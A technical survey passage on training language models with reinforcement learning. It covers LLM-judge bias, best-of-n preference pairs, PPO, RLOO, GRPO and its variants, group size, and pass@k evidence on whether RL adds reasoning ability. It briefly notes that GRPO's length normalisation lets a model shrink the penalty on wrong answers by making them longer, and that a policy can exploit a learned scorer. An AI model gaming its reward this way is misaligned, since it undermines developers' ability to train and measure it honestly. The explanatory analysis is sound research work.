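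Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. When they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model, the judge usually picked that too. Over 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning on average, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

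In self-rewarding, a model's uncertainty about which of its answers is right is probably a bigger problem than its preference for its own text over other models' text. That preference has little effect here because all the candidates come from the same model. But if the model can't tell which answer is right, its grades will be close to random or will follow surface features such as length. This could also explain the weak results in mathematics.

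*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler scheme in which the reward is the output's log-probability under the current policy. With β = 1, a perfect round of training would square each output's probability and rescale. If 42, 36 and 12 were the only possible outputs, this would have the same effect as halving the temperature, and the share of 42 would rise from 0.5 to 0.62. Such a reward can only strengthen the answer the model already gives most often, which here is wrong. A model that grades its own answers could in principle do better, since grading may reveal a mistake made while writing.

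### What a reward model learns from best-of-n pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that how the developer chooses these pairs matters even if the labels are right. They assume that the labeller follows some true reward and always identifies the best sample, and ask what reward a Bradley–Terry model learns from the pairs.

The mathematics is simplest if the rejected output is a fresh sample from the policy, independent of the chosen one. As before, π_n is the distribution of best-of-n winners. The pair with y chosen and y′ rejected then has probability π_n(y)π(y′), and the reverse pair has probability π_n(y′)π(y). When y and y′ meet, the odds that y is the chosen one are

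$$\frac{\pi_n(y)\,\pi(y')}{\pi_n(y')\,\pi(y)} = \frac{\pi_n(y)/\pi(y)}{\pi_n(y')/\pi(y')}$$

The logarithm of the odds is a difference between two scores, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. So the learned reward, up to a constant, is

$$r_n(y) = \log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)} = \log\frac{F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n}{\pi(y)} \approx (n-1)\log u(y)$$

F(y) is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score lower. The approximation holds when each output is rare, because F(y) and F⁻(y) are then both close to the quantile u. If the rejected output is the worst of a separate group of n, the reward becomes approximately (n − 1) log(u/(1 − u)). Both rewards rank outputs in the same order as the true reward, but the gaps between outputs' rewards depend on n and on which outputs the policy tends to produce.

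BOND also maximises the reward (n − 1) log u. Pukdee and colleagues analyse only the reward model, but DPO minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss, so their formula also indicates what policy DPO would reach. A policy trained perfectly on such pairs with β = 1 would match best-of-n. With β = 0.1 and n = 8, the factor on each output's probability would be about u⁷⁰, as in best-of-71. The usual small values of β therefore make the policy favour outputs with high u much more strongly than best-of-n does with the same n.

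In practice, developers take the rejected output from the same group as the chosen one, and the formula no longer holds. When the rejected output is sampled independently, it is better than the chosen one with probability 1/(n + 1), and these reversals keep the learned gaps finite. Within a group, the chosen output always scores higher, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, and there is no best finite reward unless the developer limits the size of rewards. With such a limit, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach those of the independent case as n grows. The remaining difference is at most proportional to 1/(n − 1) for best against random and shrinks exponentially for best against worst. These results establish little about small groups, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

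### How many samples to draw for each pair

When a reward model is trained on a limited number of pairs, a larger n increases the margin, the gap in learned reward between two outputs, roughly in proportion to n. This makes an estimation error less likely to reverse their order. But a larger n also reduces connectivity, a measure of how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter in use, because the same few top outputs are chosen repeatedly.

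Both effects appear in the running example if the eight outputs are equally likely and the rejected output is drawn independently. Going from n = 2 to n = 8 increases the learned gap between samples 1 and 5 from 0.14 to 0.99, while the comparison between sample 7 (36, with a score of 0.4) and sample 4 (42, with a score of 0.3) drops from one pair in 56 to about one in 18,000. The reward model ranks samples 7 and 4 correctly but samples 1 and 5 incorrectly, so here the larger group amplifies the error and nearly eliminates the correct comparison.

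Pukdee and colleagues combine the effects in a bound on accuracy. In this bound, the error from limited data is proportional to 1/(n²λ), where λ is the connectivity and can shrink exponentially with n. They recommend drawing large groups when labels are scarce. When labels are plentiful, they recommend drawing small groups and using the saved computation for more pairs.

On synthetic data, the best n did fall as the number of pairs rose. With 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. A second experiment used real prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the ground truth. Large groups again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs small groups only matched them. Pairing the best answer with the worst did better than pairing it with a random one when there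 were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many.

The advice depends on how much work a label takes. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs from groups of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from groups of two, but required twice as many samples. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best of n takes about log₂ n comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons. If judged two at a time, the groups of 16 would need 15 comparisons each, or 30,720 in total, instead of 8,192. They save labelling effort only if someone can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is plausible for images but not for long answers.

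Developers can also change which outputs enter the groups. The margin between two outputs grows faster with n when more of the policy's outputs fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it, as Pukdee and colleagues' theory predicts if the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers. On GSM8K, removing answers from the middle of the range helped. The theory can also explain this result, because the model's answers were already mostly good, but the explanation depends on knowing where in the quality range the test comparisons fall.

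### Better is not the same as acceptable

Even a correct label shows only which output in a pair is better, and both may be bad. The Bradley–Terry model can't be used to distinguish two good outputs from two bad ones, because adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Developers who treat "chosen" as "good" may therefore reinforce the less bad of two failures, as with samples 1 and 8.

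Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving labellers an outside option, a term from economics for choosing none of the alternatives. If rejecting everything has a reward of zero, the probability of choosing output i from J outputs is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(R_i)}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\exp(R_j)}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option and sets the zero point of the reward scale. A typical labeller would accept an output with a positive reward and refuse one with a negative reward. The threshold can differ between prompts, because people tolerate more in a story than in a factual answer.

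The experiment was small. A Gemma model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier, rather than human labellers, decided whether each result was positive enough to accept. As the number of samples in best-of-n increased from 1 to 32, average quality rose, but the number of unacceptable outputs that the reward model approved also rose from 104 to 210.

Rho and Lee's remedy is to sample in batches, require a higher score as the total number of samples grows, and give no answer if no sample passes. With two batches of 16, this cut false approvals from 210 to 63. They describe the loss in average quality as negligible, but the system also declined to answer much more often, and the share of acceptable outputs it approved fell from 95.4% to 65.7%.

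The model also assumes that labellers judge each output independently. If every output has a reward of −2, it predicts that a labeller will accept an output from a group of two 21% of the time and from a group of eight 52% of the time. That increase makes sense if the eight outputs are different attempts, but not if they all make the same mistake.

Rho and Lee used the outside option only to select outputs, but it could also improve training pairs. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already let annotators mark both answers as invalid, and its developers removed those pairs before training. This would have removed the pair of samples 1 and 8 if the labeller knew that the correct answer was 36, but not if the labeller, like the reward model, rated 42 highly.

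## Comparing every sample with its group, from 2024

A preference pair uses only two samples from a group of eight. From 2024, researchers increasingly returned to reinforcement learning on the whole group, weighting each sample by how far its reward is above or below the others'. The leave-one-out baseline for this dated from 2019, but researchers now used it to train large language models, in place of the most compute-intensive part of PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF.

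### What PPO's value network costs

PPO gives every token its own advantage. Its value network reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the final reward, and a token's advantage depends largely on how much that prediction changes after it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO has to load up to four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. The value network takes up memory, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is also hard to train, because the reward model normally scores only the finished answer, while the value network should be accurate at every token.

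PPO's other main device is clipping. Generating text is slow, so developers like to make several updates from the same samples, but after the first update those samples come from a slightly outdated policy. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the software sampled it. With A as the advantage, it then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

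where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops gaining from further increases once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops losing probability after a 20% fall. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains, so the update can correct the mistake. Clipping isn't a hard limit, because updates for other tokens can still push the ratio further.

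Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Cohere, argued that RLHF needs little of PPO's complexity. Researchers designed PPO for policies that start nearly random, where one bad update can do great damage. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradients should be less erratic.

Their evidence includes a test of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on its value network. At λ = 1, the advantage uses the reward the answer received, and the value network only supplies a baseline. Lowering λ replaces part of that reward with the network's predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference.

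They then treated the whole answer as a single action and used leave-one-out as the baseline, a method known as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). In their tests on dialogue and summarisation, RLOO consistently outperformed PPO, DPO and RAFT, which trains only on winning samples. A simpler policy gradient without groups also beat PPO, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, but it still subtracted a learned baseline. This result is therefore evidence against replacing real outcomes with predictions. It is consistent with the finding in *ReMax* that REINFORCE is too noisy without any baseline.

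### GRPO step by step

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but has no value network. For each question, the software draws G samples from the current policy and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

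In the running example, the verifier gives three samples a reward of 1 and five a reward of 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct sample has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Every token in a sample receives that sample's advantage. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, and this gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

For token t of sample i, the software then computes

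$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

It averages L over the |y_i| tokens of each sample, then averages those results over the G samples, and the update maximises the final average. D estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token:

$$D = \frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi} - 1$$

This estimate is never negative. Its first term averages 1 over tokens drawn from the policy, which cancels the −1, so the estimate's average is exactly the KL divergence. In RLHF with PPO, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, but GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so the advantages depend only on the rewards.

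Adding a constant to all the scores in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This suits reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero point. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. If four samples score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed a test and four had passed.

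Using the whole group can reduce the effect of a scorer's mistake. In the running example, the reward model overrates sample 1, which answers 42 and has the highest advantage, +1.45, so best-of-n would choose 42. But the advantages of the three samples that answer 36 add up to +1.15, against +0.60 for the four that answer 42. If the eight outputs were equally likely and the only ones possible, a small first update would therefore add more probability to 36 than to 42. This protection is temporary, because with enough training on the same scores the model would still end up producing sample 1.

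DeepSeek tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters that it had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training used about 144,000 questions, 64 samples per question and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. It also rose on two Chinese benchmarks that the reinforcement learning data didn't cover, for example from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH. These gains don't show how the group baseline compares with a value network. The experiments by Xiong and colleagues, in which GRPO beat PPO on both models, are more direct evidence.

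DeepSeek made only one update per round of sampling, so the ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. Clipping matters more when developers reuse samples for several updates. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO and varied the number of updates per round. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 42.6% with 8 updates, 42.2% with 64 and 39.0% with 128.

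Clipping can also stop a model from learning. In a test with a fixed set of samples, GRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 33.0% to only 39.6% after 400 updates. Another version measured the ratios against a regularly updated copy of the policy and corrected separately for the age of the samples. Its accuracy reached 58.3% after 240 updates but then fell to 42.7%, so looser limits on the policy's changes allowed faster learning but also a later collapse.

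### DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of GRPO

GRPO became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no worked solutions to imitate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came only from rule-based checks, which covered answers, code execution and output format. R1-Zero still learned to reason well, which the survey treats as evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out this ability without human-written reasoning.

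R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek therefore trained first on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with group comparison and an added reward for keeping to one language. It next used rejection sampling to collect good outputs, combined them with other data into about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned the model on them. A final round of reinforcement learning, also with group comparison, added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to the rule-based rewards.

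*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) credits R1 with making GRPO popular and says R1's post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. R1's success shows that GRPO works at scale, but it isn't evidence that GRPO is better than RLOO, because R1 also depended on a strong pretrained model, rewards that were hard to exploit and several rounds of fine-tuning.

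### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO and RLOO differ mainly in the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its effect exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose k of the G samples are correct. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct samples and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. The group's average reward is k/G, and its standard deviation is

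$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and differences in length, the update for the question is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\cdot\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}\,s_+ \;-\; (G-k)\cdot\frac{k/G}{\sigma}\,s_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,\sigma}\,(s_+ - s_-) = \sigma\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

The last step holds because k(G − k)/G² is σ². The difference between correct and wrong samples, s₊ − s₋, sets the direction of the update, and the standard deviation σ scales it. Without the division by σ, the multiplier would be σ². The table shows both multipliers for groups of eight.

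| Correct samples out of 8 | Multiplier with division (σ) | Multiplier without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The division therefore makes a group with one correct sample count 66% as much as an evenly split group, rather than 44%. According to Bay and Yearick, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified this as a bias related to a question's difficulty, removed the division, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Its advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor, so on average it follows the gradient of accuracy.

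GRPO pursues a different goal. If p is the probability that a sample is correct, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)) in large groups, so GRPO follows

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

By this measure, raising a question's success rate from 5% to 10% counts nearly twice as much as raising it from 45% to 50%. Going from 90% to 95% counts the same as going from 5% to 10%, so the division gives extra weight to nearly solved questions as well as hard ones. This is a flaw only if the developer wants to maximise average accuracy on the training questions. A developer who cares more about rare successes might prefer GRPO's weighting, or one that favours only the hard questions.

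Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. Very easy and very hard problems contributed 24.7% of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it. In a simulated training run, GRPO raised the success rates of the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation represented each of its 6,000 prompts as an adjustable success probability and contained no language model, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a language model would learn more from hard problems.

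Dr. GRPO also addresses a length bias in GRPO, which divides each sample's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives one fifth as large a penalty per token as a wrong answer of 200 tokens, so a model can reduce the per-token penalty for wrong answers by making them longer.

DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2025, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight regardless of the length of its response. The formula appears in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025). DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation but raises the upper clipping limit. The usual limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach.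 *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools for mathematics, adopts the higher limit because unlikely tokens can be critical in complex reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that a higher limit kept the policy more varied.

Both projects also drop the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Dropping it is less risky with a reliable verifier than with a reward model, which the policy could overoptimise.

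### Silent groups

If all the samples in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group is silent. For a question with success probability p, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success probability p | Silent with G = 2 | Silent with G = 8 | Silent with G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 0.375 | 53% | 2.4% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 43% | 0.1% |
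| 0.05 | 91% | 66% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 92% | 53% |

The running example, with p = 0.375, is therefore an unusually favourable question. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal, because the model that produced the recorded success rates solved many of the problems almost always or almost never. Drawing groups from the recorded results gave nearly the same figure. As questions become easier for the model during training, more groups contain only correct samples.

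DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose samples all succeed or all fail and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Zhang and Zhang's version takes 256 questions at a time, draws eight samples for each and keeps only the mixed groups. If 32 such rounds don't fill the batch, training stops with an error. At a success rate of 5%, one mixed group requires an average of about three groups, or 24 samples. Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups per update steady but doesn't recover the computation used on the discarded ones.

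Bay and Yearick describe GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO as three operations on the standard deviation. The description fits Dr. GRPO well but says less about DAPO. A silent group's update is already zero, so discarding the group changes nothing about what its question contributes to the reward gradient. It only makes room in the batch for another question. (If there is a KL penalty, discarding the group removes that group's share of it too.)

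Another remedy is to draw more samples for questions that need them. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 samples at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5% to get 95% of the update that a very large group would give on average. Developers would have to estimate the success rate in advance, for example from an earlier pass through the data.

A finer scorer could also break the tie. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of a solution. The software normalises the step scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Eight samples with the same wrong answer can then receive different scores if their reasoning differs in quality. A judge could also compare the solutions in pairs and rank them. But both approaches bring back a learned scorer, with errors that the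 policy can learn to exploit.

Silent groups, whose samples all receive the same reward, also waste less training signal than the percentages suggest. If a model fails a question 95% of the time, the ideal advantage of a wrong sample is only −0.05, so the model has almost nothing to learn from another failure, whether or not the group is silent. The main waste is the computation spent looking for a rare success.

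### Are group advantages biased?

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether comparing a sample with its group is sound. Zhou and colleagues analyse the leave-one-out version, without the division by the standard deviation. They rewrite its gradient as an average over all pairs of samples in the group:

$$\hat{g} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_j \mid x)\big]\,(r_i - r_j)$$

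Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. Of the 28 pairs in the running example, 13 have equal rewards and cancel out, and the other 15 pair a correct sample with a wrong one. Group methods are therefore closely related to training on preference pairs, but they use every pair and weight each one by its difference in reward.

The theory of U-statistics, which dates from 1948, implies that with large groups this unbiased estimate is almost as precise as one that uses the question's exact success rate, p, as its baseline. In a rough calculation, the variance of an advantage is p(1 − p) with the exact rate. Using the average of the other G − 1 samples instead multiplies that variance by G/(G − 1), an increase of 14% for groups of eight and 1.6% for groups of 64.

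Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with small Qwen models. At G = 8, the group method's error was already close to the ideal method's, and at G = 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. REINFORCE without a baseline had the largest error in every case.

They also prove that no baseline depending only on the prompt does better in large groups, provided the size of a sample's gradient is unrelated to its reward. The one-weight policy doesn't meet this condition, which is why its ideal baseline differed from the average reward.

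Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the opposing claim in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They consider only the groups that lead to an update, which are those with both correct and incorrect samples. Suppose a question has a success rate of 5%. A mixed group of eight contains at least one correct sample, so its average reward is at least 0.125. The mean across all such groups is 0.149, about three times the true rate. The baseline is therefore too high, and the advantages are too low. For easy questions, the error is reversed.

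The results don't conflict. About 66% of groups for this question give no training signal, nearly all because every sample fails. The average reward in those failed groups is too low, and including them brings the overall average back to 0.05. Yang and colleagues state that the error averages to zero across all groups.

The result also matters less in practice than it first appears to. On this question, a correct sample has an average advantage of 0.83 in mixed groups, when it should have 0.95. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from including the sample's own reward in the group average, which multiplies every advantage by 7/8, and leave-one-out corrects it. Wrong samples receive too large a penalty in mixed groups but none in silent ones, and the two errors offset each other. Even if the software kept resampling the same question until it got a mixed group, the average update would still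 point in the right direction, though the question would have about three times its usual weight.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's accuracy over earlier batches and gives hard questions more weight. They report consistent gains on five mathematics benchmarks. But giving hard questions more weight changes the training objective, as dividing by the standard deviation does. The gains may therefore show only that hard questions deserve more weight, not that the original baseline was wrong.

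### How large a group should be

With a fixed number of samples N per update, a developer can cover many questions with small groups or fewer questions with large ones. Zhou and colleagues show that the error of the update then has the form

$$\frac{c_1 G}{N} + \frac{c_2}{N} + \frac{c_3}{G N}$$

The first term reflects the noise from covering fewer questions and depends on how much the gradients differ between questions. The last term reflects the noise from using a small group as the baseline. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best group size of √(c₃/c₁), which depends on the model and the data but not on the budget.

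They tested this on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 1,024 samples per update and five training runs for each group size. A group size of 32 was best at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. On MATH, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once for each combination of budget and group size. The table gives its test accuracy in percent.

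| Samples per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best group size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest. Zhou and colleagues suspect the shift came from the limited set of questions, which their theory doesn't account for, but chance is an equally good explanation. In the first row, groups of eight scored about two points or more below groups of four and 16, a dip the theory doesn't predict. In the last row, all six results lie within one point of each other. The results show most clearly that group size made little difference between 4 and 128 when the total number of samples stayed the same.

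In a group of two, the samples give no training signal if both are correct or both are wrong. Otherwise, the correct sample has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. Every mixed pair has the same standard deviation, 0.5, so dividing by it no longer affects how much a question counts, and GRPO becomes Dr. GRPO with twice the learning rate. On average, a pair follows the gradient of plain accuracy. Pairs score poorly on Bay and Yearick's measure because it takes GRPO's own weighting as the ideal. At p = 0.375, the average update from a pair is 48% of what a very large group would give, compared with 92% for groups of eight.

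Noise is a fairer measure. By the same rough calculation as before, a pair has twice the variance of an ideal baseline and a group of eight has 1.14 times as much. For a given set of questions, pairs therefore need about 1.75 times as many samples to give an equally precise update. But with pairs, the same number of samples covers four times as many questions. This could be a good trade when questions are plentiful and varied, even though more than half of all pairs provide no training signal because both samples get the same reward.

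The number of samples per question varies widely. DeepSeek used 64 in its original experiment, Xiong and colleagues used four, and Bay and Yearick call 8 and 16 conventional. How a method weights the samples may matter more than how many it draws. With eight samples per question, Zhang and Zhang's own method, Gibbs-gap policy optimisation (GGPO), averaged 46.6% on the five benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for GRPO. GGPO gives correct samples the most combined weight when only one of the eight is correct, while GRPO does so when four are correct.

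However, GGPO's weighting can't explain the whole gain. GGPO also replaced its reference model with the current policy every 160 updates. With a fixed reference, GGPO scored only 33.0%, well below GRPO. Updating GRPO's reference the same way didn't help. On a larger model, GGPO led by only 1.5 points in a single run.

### Training without groups

Some researchers question whether training needs groups. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Xu and Ding that draws only one output per question to save computation. A single sample has no group to supply a baseline, but software could keep a running estimate of each question's success rate from earlier visits. In the running example, an estimate of 0.375 would give the same advantages as subtracting the group average. Training would avoid groups whose samples all earn the same reward and so provide no training signal. A batch of 1,024 samples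 could also cover 1,024 questions, and the software wouldn't have to wait for the slowest sample in each group.

But the remembered rate has to be accurate, because errors in it make the update noisier, though they don't bias it. There is no history the first time a question appears, and later the estimate may lag behind a policy that is improving quickly. If the model now succeeds 60% of the time but the recorded rate is still 20%, wrong samples get too small a penalty.

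The advantage of a perfect memory over a group of eight is also small, at most the 14% in variance calculated above. The main reasons to use single samples are therefore to cover more questions and avoid delays. These reasons are strongest when each sample takes a lot of time and compute, as with an agent that works on a task for hours, and weakest when a developer has few questions and can generate many answers with little compute.

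### What developers disclose

Developers of open models have published much of what is known about group methods in practice. DeepSeek described GRPO and the stages of R1's training, and Zhou and colleagues name Qwen2.5 among the open models that later adopted GRPO. According to Zhang and Zhang, Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 with a squared-error objective and a regularly updated reference model instead of GRPO.

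Several reports from 2025 focus more on keeping training stable than on the baseline. Zhang and Zhang cite the MiniMax-M1 report on the mismatch between training and text-generation software. They also cite the Ling Team, whose trillion-scale reasoning model used a method that masks some contributions based on probability ratios. At this scale, small differences between tokens add up over long outputs, so correcting for outdated or mismatched samples can matter as much as the choice of baseline.

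Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI released o1 without publishing its reinforcement learning algorithm or the amount of computation it used, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 learned from groups of samples, how large any groups were, or what baseline OpenAI used. Zhou and colleagues describe R1's post-training as ten times cheaper than that of many contemporary reasoning models, including the o1 series, but outsiders can't verify the comparison with o1.

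## Rewarding the best of k attempts, 2024 to 2026

Training on groups makes a model more likely to answer correctly on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve questions it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each question, before and after training. In most of their comparisons, the trained model fell behind the original when both got hundreds of attempts, whereas it should have stayed ahead if training added ability.

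### Better first attempts, fewer solvable questions

Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics using GRPO. They drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per question on six benchmarks. The GRPO-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. A similar reversal occurred for programming and for mathematics questions with images.

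They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO with eight samples per question on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Training steps | Training questions, pass@1 | Training questions, pass@256 | Held-out questions, pass@1 | Held-out questions, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
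| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 kept falling. But training doesn't always lower pass@k at large k. On MATH-500, pass@256 was slightly higher after 150 steps than before training, and in a comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models had a higher pass@256 than the untrained one.

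Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 because the two scores respond mainly to changes on different questions. For example, a model might answer one question on a two-question test correctly 37.5% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If, after training, it answers the first correctly 90% of the time and never solves the second, average pass@1 rises from 0.20 to 0.45, while pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5.

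On the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made existing solutions more likely and added none. They also cite the high probability that the untrained model assigned to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. In programming, however, the trained model solved one question, out of a published list of about 50, that the untrained model never solved.

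Lost variety explains some of the decline. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the variety of the untrained model's outputs improved pass@k slightly, but the trained model still trailed the untrained one. Training with 32 samples per question instead of eight also helped a little.

### Does training add ability?

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A model that guesses widely could therefore appear to solve questions without reasoning correctly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning when the measure takes the reasoning into account.

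Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read each model's solutions to the hardest questions it solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. The programming results answer the objection better, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

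Another reply is that the training was too short. As Cai and colleagues summarise it, *ProRL* (2025) found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes a long run of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty and, when progress stalled, replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

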